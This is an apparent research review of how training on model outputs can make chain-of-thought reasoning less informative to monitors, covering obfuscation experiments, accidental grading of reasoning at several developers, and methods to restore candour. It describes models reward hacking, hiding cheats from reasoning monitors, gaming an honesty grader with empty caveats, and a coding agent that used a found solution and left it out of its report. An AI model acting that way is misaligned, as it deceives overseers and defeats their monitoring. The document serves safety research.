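Shah asked the July team whether this was the first setup it had tried, or whether it had relaxed one condition after another until obfuscation appeared. Needing to relax conditions would have meant that spillover is hard to produce, which would have been good news for developers. Marks replied that the team did not have to try hard. "Detector" and "ground truth" were the first forbidden terms it tested. The team tried a few versions of the judge and published results from the first one for which the output penalty seemed to be converging.

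The team based that choice on how the outputs behaved, so it did not select directly for changes in the reasoning. It may have done so indirectly, because a judge that strongly changes outputs is also more likely to change the reasoning. In the follow-up, Drori and colleagues reported that they again did not need to adjust the tasks or penalties to get the effect. Whenever the penalised content became rarer in the output and the task reward rose, that content became rarer in the reasoning too. A reader of the July note also spent two hours going through the judge code with one of the authors and found no obvious bugs, which makes a coding error less likely, although the reader did not get through all of the code.

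Shah listed several ways in which the July setting made the effect easy to obtain, so the effect may still be small elsewhere. The cheat took little or no reasoning. There was only one task, so the model could learn habits specific to it. The cheat was also the only way to earn the task reward, whereas a model with an honest alternative might respond to a penalty by cheating less. Finally, the judge graded a short explanation of each command, with the command itself removed. Such explanations closely resemble reasoning, so habits learned on one could easily carry over to the other.

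### Content the task did not need

In all of these experiments, the model could do the task without writing the penalised content. It did not need to write out a plan to copy a number from a file or pick the option given in a hint. Drori and colleagues therefore see no conflict with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. A commenter on the July note proposed a harder version of the detector puzzle, in which a final detector responds to particular combinations of three others. A 4-billion-parameter model would probably have to write out its steps, so the experiment would show whether a penalty on "detector" could still remove the word or would make the model write in some kind of code.

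Evidence from a different kind of training supports the distinction. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical reasoning that the researchers had rewritten in various styles. The training did not reward concealment, but the models' reasoning afterwards contained less unprompted disclosure. Hidden side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. This training acted directly on the reasoning text, so its effect isn't spillover, but like spillover it mainly removed text the models didn't need to write.

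Training pressure does not always make models less likely to acknowledge hints. The blog post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that models trained with a length penalty became more faithful on a test of hint acknowledgment. The penalty targeted length rather than disclosure, and it probably counted reasoning tokens too, so the result doesn't contradict the MATS team's. It does suggest that reasoning can become shorter without becoming less faithful.

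### Larger open models

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the July 2025 paper on monitorability, expected spillover to shrink as models grow and receive more training in reasoning. The MATS experiments can't test this properly because the follow-up used a different model for each task. The closest comparison is between the two terminal experiments with a judge, where the proportional fall was about the same for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

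Yan and Hewitt also cite a less directly relevant 2026 paper by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*. If the effect spreads to unseen tasks, as the title indicates, measuring it only on the training task would understate it.

Yan and Hewitt's own experiments used much larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. Besides the word-limit task, the models compared pairs of responses that people had rated equally good and were rewarded for favouring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. A third task rewarded code that passed some but not all of its tests. They trained each model three times with the faulty reward and three times with a correct one. On average, 87% of outputs exploited the faulty reward after training with it, compared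 with 5% that would have exploited it after correct training.

The reward in this study did not penalise disclosure, so the study does not replicate the MATS work and can't show how much a disclosure penalty would add. It does show how uninformative reasoning can be without one. Yan and Hewitt scored their monitor from 0 to 1 on how well it caught real exploits and avoided false alarms, and it averaged 0.13. GPT-4.1 mini, the July team's judge, averaged only 0.04. The stronger monitor did better than GPT-4.1 mini on the word-limit and coding tasks but not on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini.

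The coding results also varied widely between random seeds. In some runs, the gpt-oss models kept drafting solutions in their reasoning, and the monitor could check the draft for faults. In others, with the same model and reward but a different seed, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". For gpt-oss-20b, the monitor's score averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation just as large. An estimate from a single run, like the 40,000-episode run in July, could therefore be far from the average.

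A further test suggests that training changed the models' reasoning on the word-limit task more than it had seemed to. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and let them write the output. These outputs exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, although the limit was set so that only about a tenth of the untrained models' ordinary responses would exceed it. The reasoning included plans to stay within the limit, but it also listed many topics to cover, and that was enough to produce a long answer. A reward based only on the output had therefore changed the reasoning in a way that affected behaviour and that the monitor usually missed.

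The models could also exploit the reward openly. Yan and Hewitt had another language model guess what the reward favoured and included this description in the prompt for half of the training attempts. They trained the models to reason as if they had seen the description even when it was absent. The monitor then caught 85% of the exploits on average, up from 18%, while the share of outputs that exploited the reward fell only from 87% to 79%.

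## How does reward in frontier training differ from those experiments?

The small experiments trained one model on one task at a time. In the terminal task, nearly every attempt involved the behaviour that the grader penalised models for disclosing. Frontier developers train on many tasks at once, with several graders and for much longer. Most of these differences should reduce spillover per attempt, but longer training adds to spillover, and a model that learns from earlier models' reasoning may inherit theirs.

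### Which text the graders read

Several developers have described which text their graders receive. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the model that judged whether answers followed the policies. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning.

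OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says monitorability is a core goal of the company's research. It also attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Those changes could mean a stricter safety grader or one given more weight, which could affect the model's reasoning differently.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company works hard to avoid training on the reasoning. Partly because some runs had done so by accident, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments (tasks packaged with their tools and graders) for about a month in April 2026, and it now requires rewards to follow an agreed specification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes some coding environments that reward behaviour scored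 by another model, such as how the trained model communicates. Anthropic also employs crowd workers to choose between responses.

The newsletter thezvi quotes a similar commitment from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or using their results as a training signal, but it does use them to find and repair faulty training environments. Preference models and safety graders are separate systems from these monitors, so the commitment alone doesn't establish what they read.

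The Chinese developer DeepSeek took a different approach with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its helpfulness reward used only the final summary, but its harmlessness reward used the whole response, including the reasoning. The harmlessness reward therefore put direct pressure on the reasoning, so if R1's reasoning became less open about harmful content, that would not be evidence of spillover from training on outputs.

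### The penalty's share of the reward and how often it applies

In the word-ban experiments, once the model could solve most of the puzzles, the forbidden word accounted for most of the difference in reward between its attempts. A frontier model's output may also gain or lose reward for accuracy, clarity, length and tone, so a penalty for one admission may account for less of the difference.

Suppose these other qualities give the attempts at a prompt a standard deviation of 0.3 in reward, and admitting to a shortcut lowers the reward by 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so an admission lowers an attempt's advantage by about 0.17. If admissions were the only difference between attempts, and half the attempts contained one, an admission would lower the advantage by 2, about twelve times as much. A smaller share of the reward therefore means less spillover by either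 route, except on prompts where the attempts are otherwise equally good.

A penalty also has an effect only if the penalised property occurs, and serious misbehaviour by frontier models is much rarer in ordinary use than cheating was in the terminal task. Anthropic monitored most internal use of Mythos 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would contain a case. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.95% of outputs in typical use comply with the company's harassment policy.

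Models misbehave more in training than in ordinary use because developers choose difficult tasks and some of those tasks are faulty. During its freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Most environments were not flagged, so a penalty for disclosing cheats would apply much less often than in the small experiments.

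Every output has a tone and a length, so a preference model that gives rambling outputs lower scores can affect every attempt at every chat prompt. The rarity of misbehaviour is therefore a reason to expect less concealment of cheating, but not less spillover of style.

### Word bans and broad judgments

Training a model not to use a word in its outputs can also suppress that word in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A judgment of tone, honesty or harm covers the whole response, so it can't affect the reasoning through a single word in this way. A model can also often satisfy such a judgment by rephrasing its final message. This simplest effect of shared weights should therefore be weaker when reward depends on such judgments.

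However, a broad judgment against disclosure is a greater threat to the information that monitors need than a ban on particular words, because it can remove more meaning. In *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)*, a synonym got round the ban on "ground truth" but not a judge that penalised disclosure in any wording.

A developer's honesty grader may push the other way, because it is supposed to reward disclosure. If the grader in the earlier worked example instead subtracts 0.5 when the output fails to mention the trick, the expected rewards reverse, to 0.9 for candid reasoning and 0.6 for quiet reasoning. The conditioning route then reinforces candid reasoning as strongly as it previously discouraged it.

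Real graders penalise cheating as well as dishonesty, and they may miss cheating that the output doesn't admit. Suppose a grader subtracts *c* for any cheating it detects. It always detects an admitted cheat, detects a hidden one with probability *d*, and subtracts a further *h* when it catches the model hiding one. An admission costs *c*, while concealment costs *d*(*c* + *h*) on average. Admitting the cheat earns more reward only if

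*h* > *c*(1 − *d*) / *d*

With *c* = 0.5 and a grader that catches 80% of hidden cheats, the extra penalty for concealment only has to exceed 0.125. If the grader catches 20%, it has to exceed 2, four times the penalty for the cheating itself. Without an extra penalty, training rewards concealment whenever the grader misses any hidden cheating, even if the developer wrote the grader's instructions to promote honesty.

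So the direction of spillover depends on how well the grader can check an output against other evidence. A grader that reads only the final message, like the judge in the July experiments, relies almost completely on the model's account of what it did. It relies less on that account if it can also run the code and inspect the changed files.

### Whether the task needs the content

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to predict when training will make a model's reasoning less informative. It divides the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning text. The output reward determines what the model has to work out, and the reasoning reward determines what words it uses to do so.

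The two rewards are "in conflict" if text that scores well can't describe the work that the output requires. For example, a model may need to hack the unit tests to pass them but lose reward for writing about hacking. The rewards are "orthogonal" if some text can score well and describe the work. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since a model can describe a hack in capitals. The rewards are "aligned" if writing text that scores well makes the model do work that improves its output. A reward for sound reasoning steps might have this effect.

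Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks: inserting a backdoor (a hidden flaw) into code, and tracking a sequence of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, a length penalty created the conflict because it led the model to use ambiguous abbreviations. Conflicting rewards were also noticeably harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier attempts to train models to hide their reasoning failed.

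This framework assumes that some reward acts on the reasoning text. To extend it to a grader that reads only outputs, one can ask whether the reasoning could still describe the work the task requires if the habit the grader rewards spread to the reasoning. The table applies this extended test to rules modelled on behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models.

| Rule for the output | Effect if the habit spreads to the reasoning | Category |
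|---|---|---|
| Follow a written safety policy | The reasoning considers the policy before answering | Aligned |
| Ask the user before a high-risk action | The reasoning considers the risk before acting | Aligned |
| Report faults in finished work | The reasoning looks for faults, which the model can then fix | Aligned |
| Leave out judgmental caveats | The reasoning has fewer caveats but the same steps | Orthogonal |
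| Keep the message short | The reasoning becomes shorter and may lose necessary steps | Orthogonal, then in conflict |
| Show no sign of cheating, in a task with an honest solution | The reasoning can describe the honest solution | Orthogonal |
| Show no sign of cheating, in a task that only cheating can pass | The reasoning can't describe how the model passes | In conflict |

The same rule can be harmful in one environment but not in another, as the last two rows show. The terminal task from the small experiments belongs in the last row. Most frontier tasks presumably have an honest solution, so the conflict should arise mainly in the minority that are exploitable or broken. Fixing those environments therefore protects the reasoning as well as reducing cheating.

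Discussion of company policies is the best example of useful content in the reasoning. According to OpenAI, reasoning helps GPT-5.4 Thinking follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around its safety rules. An output grader that rewards compliance therefore also reinforces writing about the policies in the reasoning.

The July team produced obfuscation easily, although Kaufmann and colleagues found conflicting rewards hard to optimise. This may be because the July cheat needed almost no written reasoning, while Kaufmann and colleagues concentrated on tasks that require it. Frontier tasks are harder than the July puzzles and need more reasoning, but cheating on them may still be as simple as copying a number from a file. A task's difficulty therefore protects reasoning about how to solve it from obfuscation more than it protects reasoning about how to cheat.

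### Training length, task mix and starting model

The standard July runs with a judge lasted 10,000 attempts. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand attempts from Mythos 5's training just to review the model's behaviour, so the full run must have been even longer. If 1% of 300,000 attempts contained an admission that a grader penalised, the model would receive 3,000 such penalties, compared with at most 10,000 in a standard July run. A longer run can therefore make up for much of the rarity of the penalised behaviour, provided that the training between penalties does not undo their effect.

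Developers can limit this exposure by introducing preference rewards later in training. DeepSeek added them only late in R1's reinforcement learning, which left less time for them to affect the reasoning. This timing might matter, since the reasoning disclosed even less in the one longer July run.

Mixing in other tasks works against spillover. A mathematics problem with no disclosure penalty doesn't add to spillover through conditioning, and if planning aloud helps to solve it, the task reward reinforces planning aloud. A habit of leaving things out would have to persist through thousands of tasks where it might hurt performance. But a mixture also lets the model learn where the penalty applies, so spillover could be small on average but large in contexts that resemble the penalised ones.

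The starting model matters too. Korbak's prediction that spillover would shrink with more reasoning training fits an argument in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. When a user asked an older chat model to "think step by step", the reasoning was part of its answer, so it had to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning to treat its chain of thought as private and free from penalties. If a model has learned to distinguish its reasoning from its output before its outputs are heavily graded, new output habits should be less likely to spread to the reasoning through shared weights.

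However, a new model can also learn from the reasoning of older ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, included chains of thought. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, which may or may not have included reasoning. If output penalties made an older model's reasoning less candid, a new model that learned to imitate it could start out less candid too.

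The KL formula from the earlier example illustrates how this could build up. With β = 0.5, one round of training lowered the share of candid reasoning from 50% to 36%. If a successor started at 36% and received the same penalty, its share would fall to 24%, and a third model's would fall to 15%. Comparing each model with its own starting point would show falls of about 14, 12 and 9 percentage points, although the total fall would be 35 points. Developers could also use this inheritance to restore candour, by selecting especially open reasoning for the new model to learn from.

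### Preference models that score only the response

Two published methods come close to isolating the effect of a preference model on hidden reasoning. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes Thought Preference Optimization, which Meta researchers developed for general instructions. They started with a model that had learned to answer directly, and they had no examples of good thoughts. They prompted the model to write its thoughts and then a response, both in ordinary language, and sampled several outputs for each instruction.

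They then trained the model to prefer some outputs over others, judging only the quality of the responses. A thought became more or less likely depending on the response that followed it. The method deliberately uses the conditioning route. Developers call this learning to think when it makes thoughts more useful, but the same mechanism could remove a thought that tends to lead to unpopular responses.

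*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) applied online reinforcement learning to the same problem. The models had to write long reasoning before responding to varied real-world prompts, and a preference model supplied the reward. Scores rose by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and by 1 to 3 points on tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge. The method also worked on base models that had not first learned from example responses.

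These results show that a preference reward can train useful reasoning outside mathematics and code. But the benchmarks measure responses, and a better response doesn't show that the reasoning before it was faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues also analysed how their trained models planned their responses, which can describe the style and content of the reasoning. Testing its faithfulness requires something like the planted hints in earlier experiments.

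The preference score made up a much larger share of the reward in these methods than it is likely to in frontier training, so these methods would be well suited to detecting spillover of style. They are less suited to detecting concealment, because ordinary chat prompts seldom give a model anything to hide, and a preference model is unlikely to score a response lower for what it discloses.

### The imagined reviewer

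A frontier training run in February 2026 produced a clear example of outputs adapting to a grader. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

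Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments. The habit had spread from one set of tasks to another within days, which is a reason to doubt that mixing tasks always keeps a grader's influence local. The episode does not show that the habit spread from outputs to reasoning, because code comments and replies are outputs and Anthropic does not say whether the reasoning also addressed the reviewer.

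The caveats also complicate the case for honesty graders. If generic caveats earn the same reward as real admissions, a model can get that reward by adding them after any reasoning. The grader then stops favouring candid reasoning, and readers have to find any real admission among the caveats.

Anthropic later studied a related habit in more depth, examining how often a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released model represented the fact that a grader would score its work. For each coding transcript, the researchers used natural language autoencoders, which translate a network's activations into words, to describe the activations at 50 random tokens. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader that the text did not mention.

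Such awareness was common in environments where model-based graders were easy to exploit, and it became more common during training. Most of it was a passive belief that someone or something would grade the work. Some descriptions suggested that the model was choosing its actions to please the grader, and these came almost exclusively from the easily exploited environments. The model almost never mentioned any of this in its text. Because the autoencoders' descriptions can include false details, the researchers also checked the activations against patterns derived from prompts about graded coding, and the results agreed.

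To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the corresponding activations. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or say that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, as expected if the graders had been encouraging these habits. The content of its solutions changed little.

The model may have left its awareness of a grader unmentioned because it never tended to write about graders, so the omission is not strong evidence of spillover. A separate monitor of the reasoning flagged more references to nonexistent guidelines or instructions as training went on, although far fewer than the autoencoders did. Simple suppression would have made such references less frequent. Measuring spillover would require a second model, trained in the same environments without the graders that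 reward behaviour.

One transcript from the released model's tests shows how reasoning and output can differ. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, where nothing forbade it from looking. In its reasoning, it recognised that the task was graded and decided to use the solution, but described this as normal engineering. Its final report did not mention the solution. The reasoning included the fact a monitor would need, though with a favourable explanation, and this case would count as a success in a verbalisation rate.

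Anthropic found much less grader awareness in transcripts from internal use than in the easily exploited training environments. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the model's habits of self-presentation became less common and its reward fell, but its grader awareness decreased only modestly. Tests for spillover that resemble ordinary use could therefore miss habits that appear when a task looks like training.

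## How much training pressure does it take to change what reasoning says?

No developer has published a frontier-scale measurement that isolates spillover. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each accidentally let graders read a model's reasoning. These accidents put pressure on the reasoning directly rather than through spillover, but they give some idea of how much pressure a model can receive before its reasoning changes. Under some strong assumptions, spillover is a weaker form of the same pressure.

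### Three accidents

Anthropic had the largest share of affected training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reward code had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced these episodes to computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, most of them near the end of training.

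A grader with access to the reasoning does not always put pressure on it. If the reward code only checked whether a finished spreadsheet was correct, nothing in the reasoning could change the score. But a language model grading the same attempt against a list of desired behaviours might have lowered the score because the reasoning contained a plan to cheat. The 8% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of training that put pressure on the reasoning.

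OpenAI discovered its error after building a system to detect graders that read reasoning and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. The model's monitorability score, a measure Guan and colleagues built from three types of test, also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it reran that of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability.

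In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's reasoning by mistake and raised the share of unmentioned hacks from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this run, which also produced the Gemini 4 Argon figures given earlier, as a warning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

Cheng also quotes a 26% rise in features of the solutions associated with hacking. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, say from 1,000 to 1,260, silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801. That 10% fall in openly discussed hacks is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking terms, so the model may have discussed each hack more briefly or in milder words. On this estimate, the penalty did not reduce cheating, and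 it roughly quadrupled the cheating that a reader of the reasoning would miss.

The results from OpenAI and Google are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, a topic that came up often in the run, whereas OpenAI's grader gave much the same scores whether or not it could read the reasoning. But nobody can estimate how much training pressure produced Google's result without knowing how many attempts the run included and how large the penalty was.

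### How an average can hide a lost topic

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, before publishing them. Redwood's reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a huge, easily measured effect, but the reviewer still had doubts about small effects on rare topics.

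Redwood Research illustrates this with a hypothetical model that has power-seeking goals and mentions them in its reasoning in 0.1% of the affected attempts. The grader lowers the score of those attempts and ignores the reasoning in the others. The model learns to stop mentioning the goals, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

Neither of OpenAI's checks would reveal this. The grader's scores would differ only on the affected attempts, which are one in a thousand. A monitorability score from tests on other subjects would not change. If the tests included the topic as often as training did, losing every mention of it could lower the average detection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within ordinary variation between runs.

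The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning content at about 3%. OpenAI's staff considered this unlikely, though they could not share their reasons. They may have read enough attempts to notice a model describing power-seeking goals once in every thousand, but they would be less likely to notice the loss of something milder.

This kind of loss would hurt some uses of the reasoning more than others. A model that no longer mentions its goals in passing might still have to plan a harmful action in writing, so a monitor could still catch the action. But researchers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and the model might misbehave in small ways that need no written plan.

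Redwood Research also considers a grader that ignores the reasoning except in 1% of cases, when the reasoning changes its score by one point on a ten-point scale. This pressure would be spread across many topics, so the reviewer expected OpenAI's monitorability score to show any dangerous damage.

### A small share of a very large run

OpenAI's comparison of graders puts only a loose limit on how much the reasoning could have affected the scores. The grader that saw the reasoning agreed with versions that didn't see it about as often as those versions agreed with each other when OpenAI slightly varied their prompts. If changing the prompt slightly alters, say, 3% of scores, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning altered another 1%. Redwood's reviewer therefore used 1% of scores as the upper limit, and conservatively assumed that each altered score moved from one end of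 the scale to the other.

Multiplying this by the share of attempts that the grader scored gives the largest dose consistent with the evidence:

1.5% × 1% = 0.00015, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

The hypothetical power-seeking model receives a smaller dose, because only 0.1% of the affected attempts lose reward:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.000015, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for this second product too, which makes the hypothetical dose ten times too large. This error does not affect the upper limit.

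Redwood then assumes that effects scale linearly with pressure. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, training on *N* attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on *N*/10,000 attempts in which the reasoning accounts for all of it. Under this assumption, a tiny share of a frontier run could amount to more training than an entire academic experiment uses.

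OpenAI does not disclose the size of its runs, so the reviewer guessed ten trillion tokens for GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning. The upper-limit dose would then equal 1.5 billion tokens of training under full pressure. A standard run with a judge in the MATS experiments lasted 10,000 episodes, or 20 million tokens at an assumed 2,000 tokens per episode. OpenAI's accident could therefore have applied up to 75 times as much pressure, or 7.5 times as much with the corrected figure for the power-seeking example.

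Counting attempts instead makes the accident look smaller. This may be the better measure, because a grader typically gives one score per attempt, however long the attempt is. If GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts averaged 50,000 tokens, the run contained 200 million attempts. The upper limit would then be equivalent to 30,000 fully penalised attempts, three times the MATS run, and the power-seeking example would be equivalent to only 3,000. These lengths are guesses, but the calculation shows that Redwood's argument depends on the run being enormous.

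OpenAI had tried to answer the same worry with experiments that put training pressure on various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. It found that the amounts of training it used were not enough to change these properties. In all but one of the experiments, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties tested, but wanted OpenAI to run the same experiments on properties such as a model's tendency to mention bad motives, which might respond to training at a different speed.

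### Does the effect grow in proportion to the pressure?

Theory predicts linear scaling for the simplest form of reinforcement learning with very small updates. Redwood's reviewer knew of no strong evidence against linear scaling, but expected frontier training teams to know much more. Results from the available experiments are mixed.

Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a penalty on long reasoning, which is direct pressure. A judge then rated from 0 to 4 how fully and clearly the reasoning explained the output. On a set of difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. The second hundred steps lowered the average 77% as much as the first hundred, and 79% as much on two other sets of questions, so the decline was close to linear, with some slowing.

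In the MATS experiments, the effect slowed much more sharply. In the one longer run, the extra 30,000 episodes produced less than half as large a fall as the first 10,000. In the coding experiments by Baker and colleagues, the obfuscation appeared only late in training. A straight-line extrapolation from an early measurement would have overestimated the eventual effect in the MATS experiments and underestimated it in the coding experiments.

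The pressure also depends on how common a topic is. In the simple model from the earlier worked example, the pressure on a habit is proportional to the share of attempts that show it times the share that don't. That product is 0.25 for a habit that appears in half of all attempts, and about 0.001, or 250 times smaller, for one that appears once in a thousand. A model should therefore take much longer to unlearn a rare mention than a common one, which makes Redwood's example less likely. A rare topic could still disappear sooner if training affects it along with a more common one. For example, frequent penalties for admitting to shortcuts might also discourage writing about bad motives.

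GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can also make the pressure on the reasoning disproportionate to the grader's reaction to it. When attempts are otherwise equally good, a slight reaction could produce far more pressure than its size suggests.

### Comparing the accidents with output grading

With these reservations, accidental grading and spillover can be put on one scale. The dose from an accident is the share of episodes in which the reasoning changed the score. The dose from an output grader is the share of episodes in which the grader's reaction to the output affects the reward, multiplied by the spillover ratio. The following comparison is an illustration, not an estimate, because the developers have published neither the output grader's share nor the ratio for any frontier run.

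| Source of pressure | Share of episodes | Multiplied by | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, power-seeking example | 1.5% | 0.1% of scores changed | 0.000015 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, upper limit | 1.5% | 1% of scores changed | 0.00015 |
| Anthropic's three models, if graders reacted as rarely | 8% | 1% of scores changed | 0.0008 |
| Output grader that matters in 10% of episodes | 10% | Spillover ratio of 0.2 | 0.02 |
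| Output grader that penalises a rare disclosure | 0.1% | Spillover ratio of 0.2 | 0.0002 |

At a ratio of 0.2, an output grader that matters in 10% of episodes has a dose about 130 times the upper limit for OpenAI's accident and 25 times the figure for Anthropic's. The 0.2 comes from an invented example earlier, but spillover would exceed the OpenAI limit at any ratio above 0.0015. At 0.6, roughly the minimum that the MATS results imply, the dose would be 400 times that limit.

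The 10% figure matters more. An output grader may affect the reward in many episodes because of tone, length or accuracy, but that is weak evidence of how often it penalises an admission of cheating. If it does so in only 0.1% of episodes, the dose falls to 0.0002, barely above the upper limit for the accident. Anthropic's accident could then have been the larger source of pressure if the reasoning strongly affected its graders' scores, since the accident's dose could in principle have been as high as 0.08.

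The comparison also depends on the unit. Redwood's reviewer stated the linear rule in standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a rare but large change in score shrinks only with the square root of its frequency. Measured this way, the output grader's dose is about 5 times the accident's, rather than 130 times. Counting episodes seems more suitable for a single habit that every penalty pushes in the same direction, but no experiments at this scale support either measure.

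A more basic objection is that a model may not acquire the relevant habits through reinforcement learning. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team had expected otherwise, and cautioned that the result might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. If openness in reasoning also comes mainly from the examples, the share of rewarded episodes is a poor predictor of how open a model will be.

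Reasoning can become less open without any reward acting on it. Anwar and colleagues found this in one of their models, gpt-oss-120b, which they trained on invented documents following a recipe by Reilly Haskins and colleagues. The first set of documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. A later set described a monitor of its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained examples of obfuscated reasoning. The model continued to deny defects, and its reasoning became less open about concealing them.

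Redwood's reviewer reached the same broad conclusion as the dose comparison, without calculating a dose for spillover. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so the new models may inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor. The reviewer thought it very plausible that this inheritance and spillover each affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading does. The reviewer therefore thought activists and company staff would be wrong to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi similarly writes that developers' current uses of monitors do not seem to have applied enough pressure to degrade monitoring meaningfully, but that monitoring is becoming harder anyway, perhaps partly because of indirect pressure.

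### How readily reasoning moves back

If reasoning responds to modest pressure, training should also be able to make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the output. For each prompt *x*, the model writes a group of *n* attempts, each with reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for attempt *i* is

r = (1 / length of *oᵢ*) × [ log p(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log( average over *k* of p(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) ) ]

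The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is on average after each piece of reasoning in the group. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the bracket is zero and the reasoning gets no reward from it.

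The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. The penalty on changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. But the reward depends on the reasoning, so the training deliberately puts direct pressure on it, and the dose is close to 1.

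The researchers tried the training on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. For the model with shortened reasoning, it recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. The gain partly carried over to competition mathematics, where the model recovered only 24% of the lost score.

The other two were the monitor-evading coding model described earlier and the customer-service model that concealed defects. The table shows their average rates as counts per 1,000 attempts. The customer-service figures include only prompts that involved a defect.

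| Model | Cheats or denials | Monitor flagged | Monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before repair | 863 | 12 | 851 |
| Coding, after repair | 266 | 99 | 167 |
| Customer service, before repair | 556 | 220 | 336 |
| Customer service, after repair | 245 | 228 | 17 |

Much of the gain came from better behaviour rather than franker reasoning about the same behaviour. The coding model cheated far less often, but the monitor still missed more than three fifths of the remaining cheats. The customer-service model improved in both ways. It made fewer than half as many denials, and the monitor caught nearly all of those that remained. Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught 55% of the coding model's cheats but also raised false alarms on 20% of honest attempts, compared with 4% under the full method.

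The same training also improved models that the researchers had not degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answer would be unsafe. In the experiments on shortened reasoning, the researchers found no meaningful rise in controllability after accounting for its length. This eases the worry that such training also teaches a model to control what its reasoning reveals.

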